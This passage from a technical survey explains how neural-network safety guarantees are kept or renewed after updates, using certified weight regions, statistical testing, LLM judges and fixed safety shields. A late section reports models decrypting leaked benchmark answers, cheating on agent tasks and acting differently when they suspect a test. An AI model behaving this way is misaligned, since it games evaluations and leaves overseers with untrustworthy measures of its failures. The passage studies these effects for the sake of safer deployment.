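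Murray's solution works like margin transfer, treating the idealised network as the old version and the deployed network as the new one. A second certifier bounds how far rounding can move the scores for any input within r, and certifies an image only if the lead is large enough to cover that movement too. It takes milliseconds per image and loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10 photographs, where measurements made before deployment recovered most of the lost certificates. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program, so it must still be trusted without proof.

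For large models, researchers have so far developed narrower checks. *TAO* (2025) describes how to confirm that each operation's result falls within a set tolerance, and *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares implementations of the same model in different software frameworks. Both concern whether a device runs the model correctly, so neither shows that the model meets a specification.

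Small networks can sometimes avoid rounding. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of networks for tasks such as validating card numbers. If all the terms in a neuron's sum are whole multiples of one small unit, and their absolute values add up to at most 2²⁴ units, 32-bit arithmetic computes every partial sum exactly, in any order of addition. Using this condition, or an error bound where it didn't apply, the researchers certified 12 of 15 networks for every input in a stated domain, each in about a minute or less.

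These certificates remain valid when the owner changes the batch size, because they hold for any order of addition. They don't cover 16-bit arithmetic or some of the shortcuts that libraries use for speed. For example, a network that computes distances in a maze is exact for up to 1.39 million steps with 32-bit numbers but goes wrong at 684 steps with 16-bit numbers. An owner who switches to 16-bit arithmetic or turns on one of those shortcuts needs to re-verify the network, even though its weights are the same.

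## Certifying a range of updates in advance

Every method described so far is applied after an update exists. An owner can also certify a whole region of weight settings in advance, then keep later updates inside it. Checking an update then takes only two comparisons per weight.

The absolute-value network shows what such a region looks like. Write it as

y = v₁ · ReLU(w₁x) + v₂ · ReLU(−w₂x)

where all four weights start at 1, x lies between −1 and 1, and the specification is y ≤ 1.5. As long as no weight becomes negative, the two cases of the original proof now give y ≤ v₁w₁ and y ≤ v₂w₂. If every weight stays between 0 and 1.22, both products stay below 1.49. One proof with two cases therefore covers every update within those ranges. Another region fixes v₁ and v₂ at 1 and lets w₁ and w₂ rise to 1.5. Neither region contains the other, and which is more useful depends on the weights that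 the next update needs to change.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call such a region a locally invariant domain. It is a connected region T of weight settings that contains the current weights and satisfies

average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

The average is over the kind of data the network was trained for. The score φ measures how badly the network with weights θ′ does on input x with correct answer y, and δ is the limit on the average score. In the experiments φ is the error rate, so the specification might be "at most 10% of digits misread". A limit on the average is weaker than the specifications in earlier sections, which hold for every input in a region.

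The current weights alone form a locally invariant domain, but that domain allows no updates, so the aim is to find a large one.

### Building the box and staying inside it

The simplest region is a box, with one interval for each weight. To bound the error over the whole box, the analyser runs each example through the network with intervals in place of the weights. For instance, if a neuron receives the value 2 through a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and the value 1 through a weight between −0.3 and −0.1, its sum lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible output score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, every network in the box classifies that example correctly. No network in the box can have a higher error rate on the full set of examples than the share that fail this test.

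Interval arithmetic can check all of the infinitely many networks in the box with at most four times the computation needed to run one network normally.

To enlarge the box, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues maximise

size of the box + λ · (δ − worst-case error)

by alternating between two steps. One adjusts the ends of the intervals to raise the total. The other raises λ, the penalty, when the worst-case error exceeds the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare. Error counts change in jumps, which gives the optimiser no direction to follow, so it uses the probability assigned to the correct class instead. The final certificate uses the true error.

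After each training step, a projection moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end. If the interval is 0.42 to 0.58 and a training step moves the weight to 0.61, the projection resets it to 0.58. This guarantees that the network's error on the old task won't exceed the limit, whatever the new data or training algorithm, even if someone trains the network to fail. The guarantee also covers rounding the weights, if the rounded values stay in their intervals.

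When the network learns a second task that it must also retain, the owner computes another box and allows only weights that lie in both, so the range of allowed weights can only shrink. If each new task halved every interval, four more tasks would reduce each interval to a sixteenth of its original width.

### Correcting for a finite sample

The limit δ applies to all the data the network might meet, but the owner can measure errors only on a sample. Hoeffding's inequality gives a safety margin. For N independent examples and a failure probability β, the measured worst-case error must satisfy

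measured error ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the margin is √(4.605/20,000) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. The owner can certify a 10% limit only if the measured worst-case error is about 8.5% or less.

| Examples | Margin at 99% confidence | Highest measured error for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10.7 points | None low enough |
| 1,000 | 4.8 points | 5.2% |
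| 10,000 | 1.5 points | 8.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.5 points | 9.5% |

A single margin covers every network in the box because the measured error is already the worst case over all of them. One version of the method recomputes the box from stored examples of old tasks, drawing only 200 per task. The table shows that this is too few to certify a 10% limit with 99% confidence, even if the measured error is zero.

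The formula assumes that the owner fixed the box before looking at the certifying examples. If the optimiser used the same examples, it widened the intervals until those examples were about to fail, so new examples may fail more often. The examples that certify a box should therefore be separate from those that shaped it, and from the network's training data. The paper's text describes a held-out set, but its published algorithm passes the training data to the box computation.

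Choosing among several boxes also requires a small correction. For Split-MNIST, the optimiser runs for 200 steps and saves a box every 20, which gives ten candidates. To test all ten on the same held-out examples and use any that pass, the owner only needs to replace ln(1/β) with ln(10/β). With 10,000 examples, this raises the margin from 1.5 points to 1.9.

Other statistical methods avoid the need for the separate sample. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) describes how to fine-tune a safety classifier and certify it on the same labelled examples, which helps when such examples are scarce. The guarantee becomes weaker as the fine-tuning becomes more complex. It covers only the adapted model, so the owner would need a new certificate after the next update.

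If the specification concerns a finite list of situations, the owner can check them all and needs no margin. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning, where a network learns to choose actions by trial and error. Engineers list every state in which some action could lead directly to harm and mark the actions that are safe there. The certified box contains only networks whose top choice is safe in every listed state. In tests on small grid worlds, the networks learned new tasks and stayed safe on the old one. Listing every dangerous state would be much harder for a car on a public road than it is on a grid.

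### What the boxes allowed networks to learn

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran three groups of experiments, which differed in how much of the network could change.

| Experiment | Trained after the first task | Kept fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST: five pairs of digits, learned in turn | The whole network, two small convolutional layers and one dense layer | Nothing |
| Split-CIFAR: five pairs of photograph classes | The classifier on top | The 18-layer image network below it |
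| Hate speech and sentiment | One linear layer | The language model |

The paper's main text and appendix describe the Split-CIFAR classifier differently, as a single linear layer in one and a small multilayer network in the other. In both descriptions, the large image network stays fixed after the first task.

In the Split-MNIST tests, when the network had to tell apart all the digits seen so far, the method was competitive with the usual ways of reducing forgetting and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. On Split-CIFAR, when the task was always to separate animals from vehicles, its actual accuracy was higher than that of the other methods, but its certified accuracy was lower than theirs. A certificate has to cover the worst network in the box, which ordinary training rarely produces. The paper plots the certified accuracies but doesn't list their values.

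For the language-model tests, five models converted texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. A linear layer learned to detect hate speech in one dataset and was then fine-tuned on five other datasets. A second set of tests moved a sentiment classifier from English to other languages. In both sets of tests, the certificates guaranteed useful accuracy on the original task, and accuracy on the new tasks was often close to what fine-tuning achieved without a guarantee. The language models themselves never changed, so these results don't show that updates to a language model can be certified.

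A locally invariant domain can't guarantee performance on the new task, because its definition has to hold whatever the new data are. Leaving the network unchanged always counts as a safe update. In one Split-MNIST experiment, networks confined to an ordinary box reached an accuracy of only 0.20 on the second pair of digits, worse than guessing among the four digits seen so far. The team then fixed some weights at their current values so that the box could allow the others to change more.

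| How the team chose which weights to fix | Share fixed | Accuracy on the second pair |
|---|---|---|
| None fixed | 0% | 0.20 |
| Using data from the first pair | 5% | 0.39 |
| Using data from the second pair | 50% | 0.37 |
| Using data from the second pair | 82.5% | 0.73 |
| Using data from the second pair | 95% | 0.07 |

The best result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Achieving it also required having examples of the next task before building the box. Developers could realistically have these for a planned change, such as adding a language, but not when responding to an unexpected fault.

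A bigger box isn't always better. When the optimiser enlarged the box over 1,000 steps, the boxes that worked best for the second task appeared early. The optimiser can enlarge the box most easily by widening the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output, and changing those weights often doesn't help the model learn something new.

The extra computation is modest. Learning two pairs of digits took 43 seconds with the method and 16 with ordinary training. The paper attributes most of this overhead to building the box, which happens once, but its own timings show that this step took only 13 of the extra 27 seconds. If the rest comes from projection and related work during training, it recurs with every update.

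### Why early layers freeze

Each additional layer leaves less room for each weight to change. Suppose a network is a chain of L neurons, all with weight 1, and the output for an input of 1 must not exceed 1.5. If every weight has the same upper limit, that limit is 1.5^(1/L), which is 1.22 for two layers, 1.04 for ten and 1.008 for fifty. A better analyser could not raise these limits, because the output is the product of the weights.

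Interval arithmetic makes the problem worse in wide networks. If each layer has 100 neurons and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, any widening of the intervals entering a layer becomes 100 × 0.1 = 10 times as large in the next sums, because the bounds must cover the case where all the errors push in the same direction. Independent errors with random signs would partly cancel, and the typical error would stay about the same size (√100 × 0.1 = 1). Unless ReLU cuts the intervals back, the widening caused by a change in the first layer of a five-layer network is magnified 10,000 times by the output, while the widening caused by a change in the last layer isn't magnified.

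An optimiser that maximises the size of the box will therefore allow wide intervals in the last layers and very narrow ones in the first. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the early layers of a deep network can become effectively frozen. They also write that the method can in principle handle arbitrarily large models, but in a deep one it would mostly certify changes to the final layers, which are the easiest to bound. For a single linear layer on fixed embeddings, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each score.

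Frozen weights also make it harder to prove to outsiders that an update was safe. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that a fine-tuned model stayed within a declared limit, such as a maximum total change in its weights, without revealing the weights. For the language model GPT-2, producing the proof took about six minutes and checking it took 10.5 milliseconds. The proof covers only how the weights changed, so a certified box would still be needed to show how the updated model behaves. A limit on total change guarantees that the update stays inside the box only if the limit is no larger than the distance from the current weights to the box's nearest side. If the box allows some weights almost no movement, that distance is close to zero, and the limit must be too.

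### Boxes that move, shrink or follow the training

Wei and Liu's interval networks use the same arithmetic but don't restrict training. The verifier gives each weight an interval based on five times the largest change in one training step, then checks the specification for every combination of weights within those intervals. The result holds as long as every weight stays in its interval. When one moves outside, the verifier builds new intervals around the current weights, which it can do in the background. In a test on predicting human movement, with every layer changing, interval networks cut the average check from 3.9 seconds to 0.43, while the share of inputs verified fell only from 93.67% to 93.14%. For an image classifier, the time fell from 24 seconds to 8. The training steps were tiny, with weight changes of around 0.0005. Larger steps would require either wider intervals, which loosen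 the bounds, or more frequent rebuilding.

This method never prevents the network from learning, but it gives no assurance about an update that leaves the box. The updated network may violate the specification, and the owner will find out only when the verifier checks it.

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced InterContiNet, the first method to confine training to boxes. It was designed to stop networks from forgetting old tasks. Each task gets a box inside the previous task's box, so weights in the newest box also lie in every earlier one. The regions of weights that suit each task can have any shape, and finding where such regions overlap is NP-hard, but finding where two boxes overlap takes one comparison of interval ends per weight. The method trains each box directly by minimising the worst-case loss over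 it.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that InterContiNet's intervals often shrank to almost nothing, leaving the network hardly able to learn. They also point out that it doesn't correct for finite samples, so its guarantee covers only the examples used, not the data they came from. InterContiNet took 70 seconds on the same two pairs of digits, compared with 43 for the newer method.

In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) let the weights change without restriction and try to keep the old certificates valid. Each certificate stores an interval for every neuron, similar to Cheng and Yan's chain of sets. During retraining, the method adds a few examples from the certified input regions and penalises neuron values that fall outside their intervals. It then checks each certificate and re-verifies any property whose certificate no longer holds.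 If re-verification fails, it adjusts the neurons' bias terms.

Suppose a neuron must stay between 0 and 2, and after retraining its weighted sum ranges from 0.5 to 1.8. The neuron's constant must then lie between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, and the method uses the midpoint, −0.15. If the sum ranges from 0.5 to 3, no constant works. The method then searches for a wider interval that still proves the property, and discards the certificate if it can't find one.

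| Network | Properties proved before | Kept by ordinary retraining | Kept with added examples only | Kept by the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (42 networks) | 42 | 37 | 41 | 42 |
| Digits | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Photographs | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Income prediction | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With the added examples, only one of the 45 networks needed its constants adjusted, and that repair lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%. The method added little to the training time, but it offers no guarantee before retraining, and each new version must still be verified.

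Certificates can survive retraining even when the network's overall accuracy falls sharply. In a longer test, a digit classifier learned 0 and 1 first, then the other digits in pairs. All 25 certificates, which covered small changes to chosen images of 0 and 1, survived four rounds of retraining, but overall accuracy had fallen to 34.2% by the end. The network recognised 8 and 9 more than 95% of the time but got every digit from 2 to 7 wrong. Keeping 20% of the old training data raised accuracy to 89.5%, and all the certificates still survived.

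### Predicting where training will end

The methods above choose a safe region and try to keep training inside it. Abstract gradient training instead computes every set of weights that a planned training run could reach if some of its data changed. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to limit the damage from corrupted data. It stores an interval for each weight and widens it at every training step to allow for the worst changes to the current batch of examples and to all earlier ones. If every network within the final intervals meets the specification, so will the network that training produces.

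*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends this to the removal of data. A company that may have to delete up to n people's records can compute the region of weights that retraining could reach after any such deletion, and check which predictions are the same throughout that region. Retraining wouldn't change those predictions, so the company might not have to take the system offline while it handles deletion requests. The result holds only if retraining starts from the same weights, uses the same settings and takes the remaining data in the same order, so it doesn't cover retraining from a new random start.

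The intervals can become much too wide. For example, if training moves a single weight θ towards the average label in each batch by a fraction α of the distance, an interval of width w has a true width of (1 − α)w after the next step, plus a small amount for the changed data. Interval arithmetic treats the two uses of θ in the update as independent, so it gives (1 + α)w plus the same amount. With α = 0.1, batches of 100 and one label in each batch that could be wrong by 1 in either direction, the true width after 50 steps is 0.02 and the computed width is 2.3.

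More exact methods are slow. For a model with ten weights, 128 training examples and one label that might be wrong, interval arithmetic took 2.2 seconds and gave bounds with a total width of 340. An exact optimisation reduced the width to 15 but took 54 minutes.

The method is more useful for short fine-tuning runs on large batches. In one test, a classifier of retinal scans learned to recognise a new kind of abnormality through changes to its last layer only. About 600 of the 3,000 new scans in each batch could be mislabelled before the certified accuracy fell to the original network's. An owner who doubts the labels could use such a result to decide whether an update is safe to attempt. Computing the interval bounds usually less than doubled the training time.

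### What regulators accept

Regulators also let companies plan changes in advance, but they approve a procedure and its tests instead of a region of weights. In the United States, a law passed in December 2022 lets the maker of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release the updates described in it without a new application for each one.

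In guidance finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA asks makers who submit a predetermined change control plan for an AI-enabled device to describe the intended changes, set out how they will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The procedure for making and testing changes covers the data, the retraining, the performance measures and the results an update must achieve before release.

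The FDA approves the update procedure in advance, and the maker then measures each new version's performance on suitable test data. The guidance doesn't require a formal proof. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues interpret the approach more strictly, as requiring makers to show in advance that planned updates are safe. A certified box could strengthen an application by showing that no permitted update can raise the old task's error above a limit. The maker would still have to test each new version, partly to show that it does its new job.

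The European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The documentation has to explain the technical means of keeping the system compliant. One such means could be to certify a range of parameter values in advance and move any update that falls outside the range back into it. This would cover only requirements that can be expressed as measurable limits, such as accuracy, but not requirements such as human oversight.

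These rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

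## Renewing statistical guarantees after an update

The owner of a model that is too large for an exhaustive proof can still establish an upper limit on how often it fails. The guarantee might be that the model fails less than once in 10,000 times on inputs from a stated distribution, such as the questions customers send in a typical month. The owner establishes this by running the model on a random sample of those inputs and grading the results. The number of tests needed depends only on how low the limit is and how sure the owner wants to be, not on the size of the model.

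### Why 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests

If a model fails on a share p of inputs, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the owner needs enough tests that a model failing at rate p would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956 tests, a limit of 1 in 1,000 about 3,000, and a limit of 1 in a million about 3 million. Hoeffding's inequality, which supplied the margin for certified weight regions, would require about 150 million tests for the 1 in 10,000 limit because it ignores variance.

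All 29,956 tests have to succeed. If the plan allows one failure, it requires about 47,400 tests. A good model can also fall short by chance, since one that fails on average once in 50,000 tests has only a 55% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure.

This bound is much weaker than a guarantee for every input. A model that fails on one question in 10,000 and answers a million a day gives about 100 bad answers daily. Like SimCert's guarantee, the bound doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for the failures. It also stops holding if the mix of questions changes, even if the model stays the same.

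After an update, the old tests are evidence about a model that is no longer in use. The simplest way to link the versions is to count how often they behave differently. The new model can fail only where the old one failed or where the two differ, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + disagreement rate

Counting disagreements requires no grading, which helps when grading is the expensive part. But showing that the disagreement rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes another 30,000 runs. Counting disagreements is also of little use for language models, which seldom word an answer the same way twice. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, instead use a conservative Bayesian method that treats an old system's failure history as evidence about a replacement that engineers believe to be better.

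### Adjusting an old smoothing certificate

Disagreement saves more in randomised smoothing, a method that uses sampling to protect a whole region around an input. It turns a classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class that f chooses most often. Suppose f chooses that class with probability at least p, where p is above one half. By a theorem that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, g gives the same answer for every input within a distance

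R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 1 and p = 0.9, R is 1.28.

This guarantee covers every input within R, but it is statistical because the owner can only estimate p by running f on noisy copies. There is a small chance, 0.1% in the experiments below, that the estimate is too high and the certificate is wrong. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, so the owner has to deploy g and run f many times for each answer.

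Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, avoid estimating p afresh for an updated network. Their tool, IRS, estimates ζ, an upper bound on how often the old and new networks choose different classes under the same noise. The new network must then choose the top class with probability at least p − ζ, so the new radius is

R′ = σ · Φ⁻¹(p − ζ)

If ζ is 0.009, the radius in the example shrinks from 1.28 to 1.23. Each of the two estimates has a 0.1% risk of being wrong, so the risks add up to 0.2%.

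The saving arises because estimating a proportion near zero takes fewer samples than estimating one near a half. Estimating a proportion to within half a percentage point with 99% confidence takes 41,500 samples if the true value is 5%, and 216,900 if it is 50%. The average ζ was 0.009 for a photograph classifier with 8-bit weights and 0.006 for a larger network trained on the ImageNet collection. IRS also stores the random seeds and the old network's answers, so it only has to run the new network.

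In the best case, certifying 500 images took 0.71 hours instead of 2.91, a 4.1-fold speedup. On ImageNet, reaching one average radius took 22.5 hours instead of 27.8. The table gives average speedups at σ = 1.

| Network | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 5% pruned | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.85 | 2.65 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.39 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 3.02 | 2.60 | 2.70 | 2.25 | 1.63 |
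| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The gain shrinks with less noise, to between 1.29 and 1.42 for rounded CIFAR-10 networks at σ = 0.25. The classifier gives the same answer more often, so p is close to 1 and easy to estimate directly. Starting from scratch is also better for an owner who wants the largest possible radius, since IRS did better only when it used less than about 70% of the original number of samples.

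Ugare and colleagues tested only rounding and pruning, which are meant to preserve the network's answers, whereas fine-tuning is often meant to change them. If the original and updated networks disagreed on 10% of noisy copies, an image with p = 0.9 would keep a radius of 0.84, while one with p = 0.6 would lose its certificate.

### How many versions one test set can judge

When a model is updated often, some versions pass their tests by luck. Suppose a team tries 14 versions, each with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, and gives each one 30,000 fresh tests. Each version has a 5% chance of passing with no failures, so the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. Reusing the same labelled test set, as an owner who updates a model every day would like to do, is worse, because developers learn which changes help on those particular inputs and keep them. The score then rises without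 the model getting any better on new inputs.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, worked out how large a test set has to be to survive this. To measure accuracy to within ε for all the models that might be tested, with a chance of at most δ of any error, the owner needs

n = (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2ε²

labelled examples, where K is the number of models the calculation has to cover. If developers never see the results of H tests, K is H. If they hear "pass" or "fail" after each one, their next model can depend on everything they have heard so far. There are up to 2ᴴ such histories, and the test set has to be reliable for the model at the end of each. With ε at one percentage point and δ at 0.0001, the numbers are:

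| Use of the test set | K | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 46,052 |
| 32 models, results kept from the developers | 32 | 63,381 |
| 32 models, pass or fail reported each time | 2³² | 156,956 |
| 32 models, a new test set for each | – | about 2 million |

The number of labels needed depends on K only through a logarithm, so allowing for four billion possible histories takes only about 2.5 times as many labels as keeping the results secret. As a compromise that needs fewer labels, the owner can tell the developers each result but retire the test set as soon as a model passes. Until then the developers have heard only "fail", so there is one possible history at each step, and 63,381 labels are enough.

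All of this assumes that developers learn only one bit, pass or fail, each time a version is tested. If they see exact scores, K is larger, and if they see the failing examples and train on them, the formula no longer applies. The same correction works for rare failures. With pass-or-fail feedback on 32 versions, showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 252,000 failure-free tests instead of 30,000.

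Renggli and colleagues save labels by using the old model. When two versions give different answers on at most a share d of inputs, the difference in their accuracy varies little from one example to the next, and Bennett's inequality, which takes account of variance, gives

n = (ln K + ln(4/δ)) / (d · h(ε/d)), where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u

If disagreement between consecutive versions is limited to 10% (d = 10%), testing whether each of 32 versions is better than the last takes about 29,000 examples if the results stay secret and 67,000 if they don't. Without that limit, it would take 267,000 and 642,000 examples, respectively.

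People only need to label the tenth of these examples on which the two versions differ. Where the versions agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those examples don't affect the difference in accuracy. This cuts the work to 2,188 labels for one update, or about three hours at five seconds each. The figure doesn't account for a series of updates, and the method needs unlabelled inputs that still resemble real use.

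The researchers tried this on eight successive models that a team had entered in a competition to recognise emotions in text. Hoeffding's inequality would have required 44,268 labels to compare the models to within two points. The organisers had published 5,509, which were enough for the new method. With it, the researchers selected the seventh model over the eighth, in line with the accuracies on the test set.

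These savings suit an owner who cares about accuracy changes of one or two percentage points. But one percentage point is a hundred times the limit of 1 in 10,000, so the method can't show that a rare, dangerous failure is still as rare after an update.

### Who grades 30,000 answers

Labelling an emotion takes seconds, but judging whether a long answer contains harmful advice can take an expert several minutes. Developers therefore often use another language model as the judge, which makes mistakes of its own. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, measure those mistakes on a small set of answers that people have labelled and correct for them. If the judge flags a share t of bad answers and a share f of good ones, a true failure rate of α shows up as a flagged share of

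α′ = f + (t − f) · α

Certifying a failure rate below α requires the flagged share to fall below α′ by a margin that covers sampling error and the uncertainty in t and f. For example, if α is 25% and the judge flags 90% of bad answers (t) and 10% of good ones (f), then α′ is 30%. With 10,000 judged answers and 100 human labels, 25 of them for bad answers, the margin for 95% confidence is 5 points, almost all of it due to having only 100 human labels. The model therefore passes if the judge flags less than 25% of its answers, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 19%.

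The correction is impractical for rare failures. Suppose the judge flags 1% of good answers. It would then flag 1.009% of answers from a model that fails at the limit of 1 in 10,000, and 1% from a perfect model. Telling the two apart would take millions of answers and human labels. It is cheaper to have people check every flagged answer, about 300 in 30,000. If the judge catches 90% of failures, the owner then needs about 33,300 tests instead of 30,000. But an update may introduce failures that the judge is worse at spotting, so the owner also has to measure the 90% again.

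### What fine-tuning does to safety behaviour

Experiments on language models give little support for skipping these tests when an update has nothing to do with safety. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Kaplan then asked the models unrelated questions, such as whether they would take more resources or access than a task needed. The table shows how many percentage points the share of acceptable replies fell, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

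| Harmful share of training data | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | – |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | – |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

The first two columns come from the same weights. When Qwen reasoned before answering, training data that was three-quarters harmful had no detectable effect. With reasoning off, its share of acceptable replies fell by 30 points. Shortening or disabling reasoning, which operators often do to save money, is therefore an update in its own right, and a test result holds only for the reasoning setting used in the test.

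Kaplan also found that the smallest change the test could reliably detect was between about 3 and 11 points, depending on the model and the reasoning setting. The 180 questions were six paraphrases each of 30 basic ones, and because answers to paraphrases tend to be correlated, they count as 30 independent samples. Halving the smallest detectable change would take four times as many basic questions. An owner also can't obtain the 30,000 independent tests described above by rewording 500 prompts.

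Harmless training data can weaken safety behaviour too. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice, Qwen refused 79% of harmful requests, down from 87%, though the drop could be due to chance because the test used only 35 requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports far larger effects from fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples. One model complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard set before fine-tuning and 83% afterwards. Choosing examples that conflicted less with its safety training reduced this only to 54%. These experiments retrained all of the weights, while Kaplan trained a small set of added ones, which may explain part of the difference.

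Fine-tuning can make a model's behavior better or worse, and the change can be small. In *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), fine-tuning made the model worse on measures such as stereotyping or truthfulness in three of four settings and better in the fourth. Kaplan cites a 2025 study in which Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code, and the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.07% to 0.68%. Even after this tenfold increase, a test of 100 questions would find no misaligned answers about half the time.

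### Repeated tests and models that recognise them

Developers and government testers repeat some tests from one model to the next. Anthropic runs an automated audit of its Claude models' behaviour and reports the scores beside those of earlier models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how easily monitors can catch new models misbehaving. These comparisons can show that an update has made a model worse, but they don't bound its failure rate in use, because the test scenarios are not a random sample of what users ask.

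Public benchmarks also become less reliable when models can find the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to a web-search test had leaked onto the web through papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test and decrypted the answers.

A model that recognises a safety test creates a more serious problem. The 30,000-test calculation assumes that the model behaves the same on test inputs as on real ones. If it behaves differently when it suspects a test, the result bounds only its failure rate under test, and adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that oversight depends on are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude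 Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic's audit looks for internal signs that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little idea of how much this awareness changes the results, or in which direction.

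It is not obvious whether a model will do better in safety tests or in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and the correct purpose had the opposite effect from an incorrect one.

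The gap can also change from one version to the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment that added one line to a task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. An owner who had measured the gap on Fable 5.1 and applied the same correction to Fable 5.2 would have badly underestimated how often it cheats. OpenAI has begun to track the gap directly, but this requires records of real use, which don't exist for a new version until after its release.

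## Verifying a fixed component around a changing model

The guarantees described so far are about the model itself, so they may no longer hold after an update. Engineers can avoid most of the work of re-verifying them by putting a small, fixed component between the model and the system it acts on. The component checks each action the model proposes and replaces any that would break a rule. Its proof assumes nothing about the model, so it still holds after any model update. The rule works like the stable interfaces that keep proofs of ordinary software easy to maintain.

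### A speed limiter that overrides a learned driver

Suppose a neural network drives a car, and a speed limiter has to keep the car from hitting anything ahead. The limiter's rule depends on the car's speed v, the longest delay ρ before the brakes respond, the highest acceleration a during that delay, and the weakest deceleration b that full braking can be relied on to produce. In the worst case, the network accelerates as hard as it can for the whole delay, and then the car brakes to a stop. It travels

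D = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 5 m/s²,

D = 10 + 0.25 + 21²/10 = 54.35 metres

The limiter orders full braking as soon as the gap to a stationary obstacle falls to D. The car can still stop in time while the gap is larger than D, and D is long enough to allow for anything the network does before the brakes respond. The complete proof doesn't use the network's weights.

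If the obstacle is a moving car, the limiter can subtract the shortest distance in which that car could stop from the required gap. A car ahead also travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at up to 8 m/s² needs at least 25 metres to stop, so the required gap falls to 29.35 metres. This rule comes from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the rear car can behave arbitrarily during the delay, so the rule suits an unverified driver.

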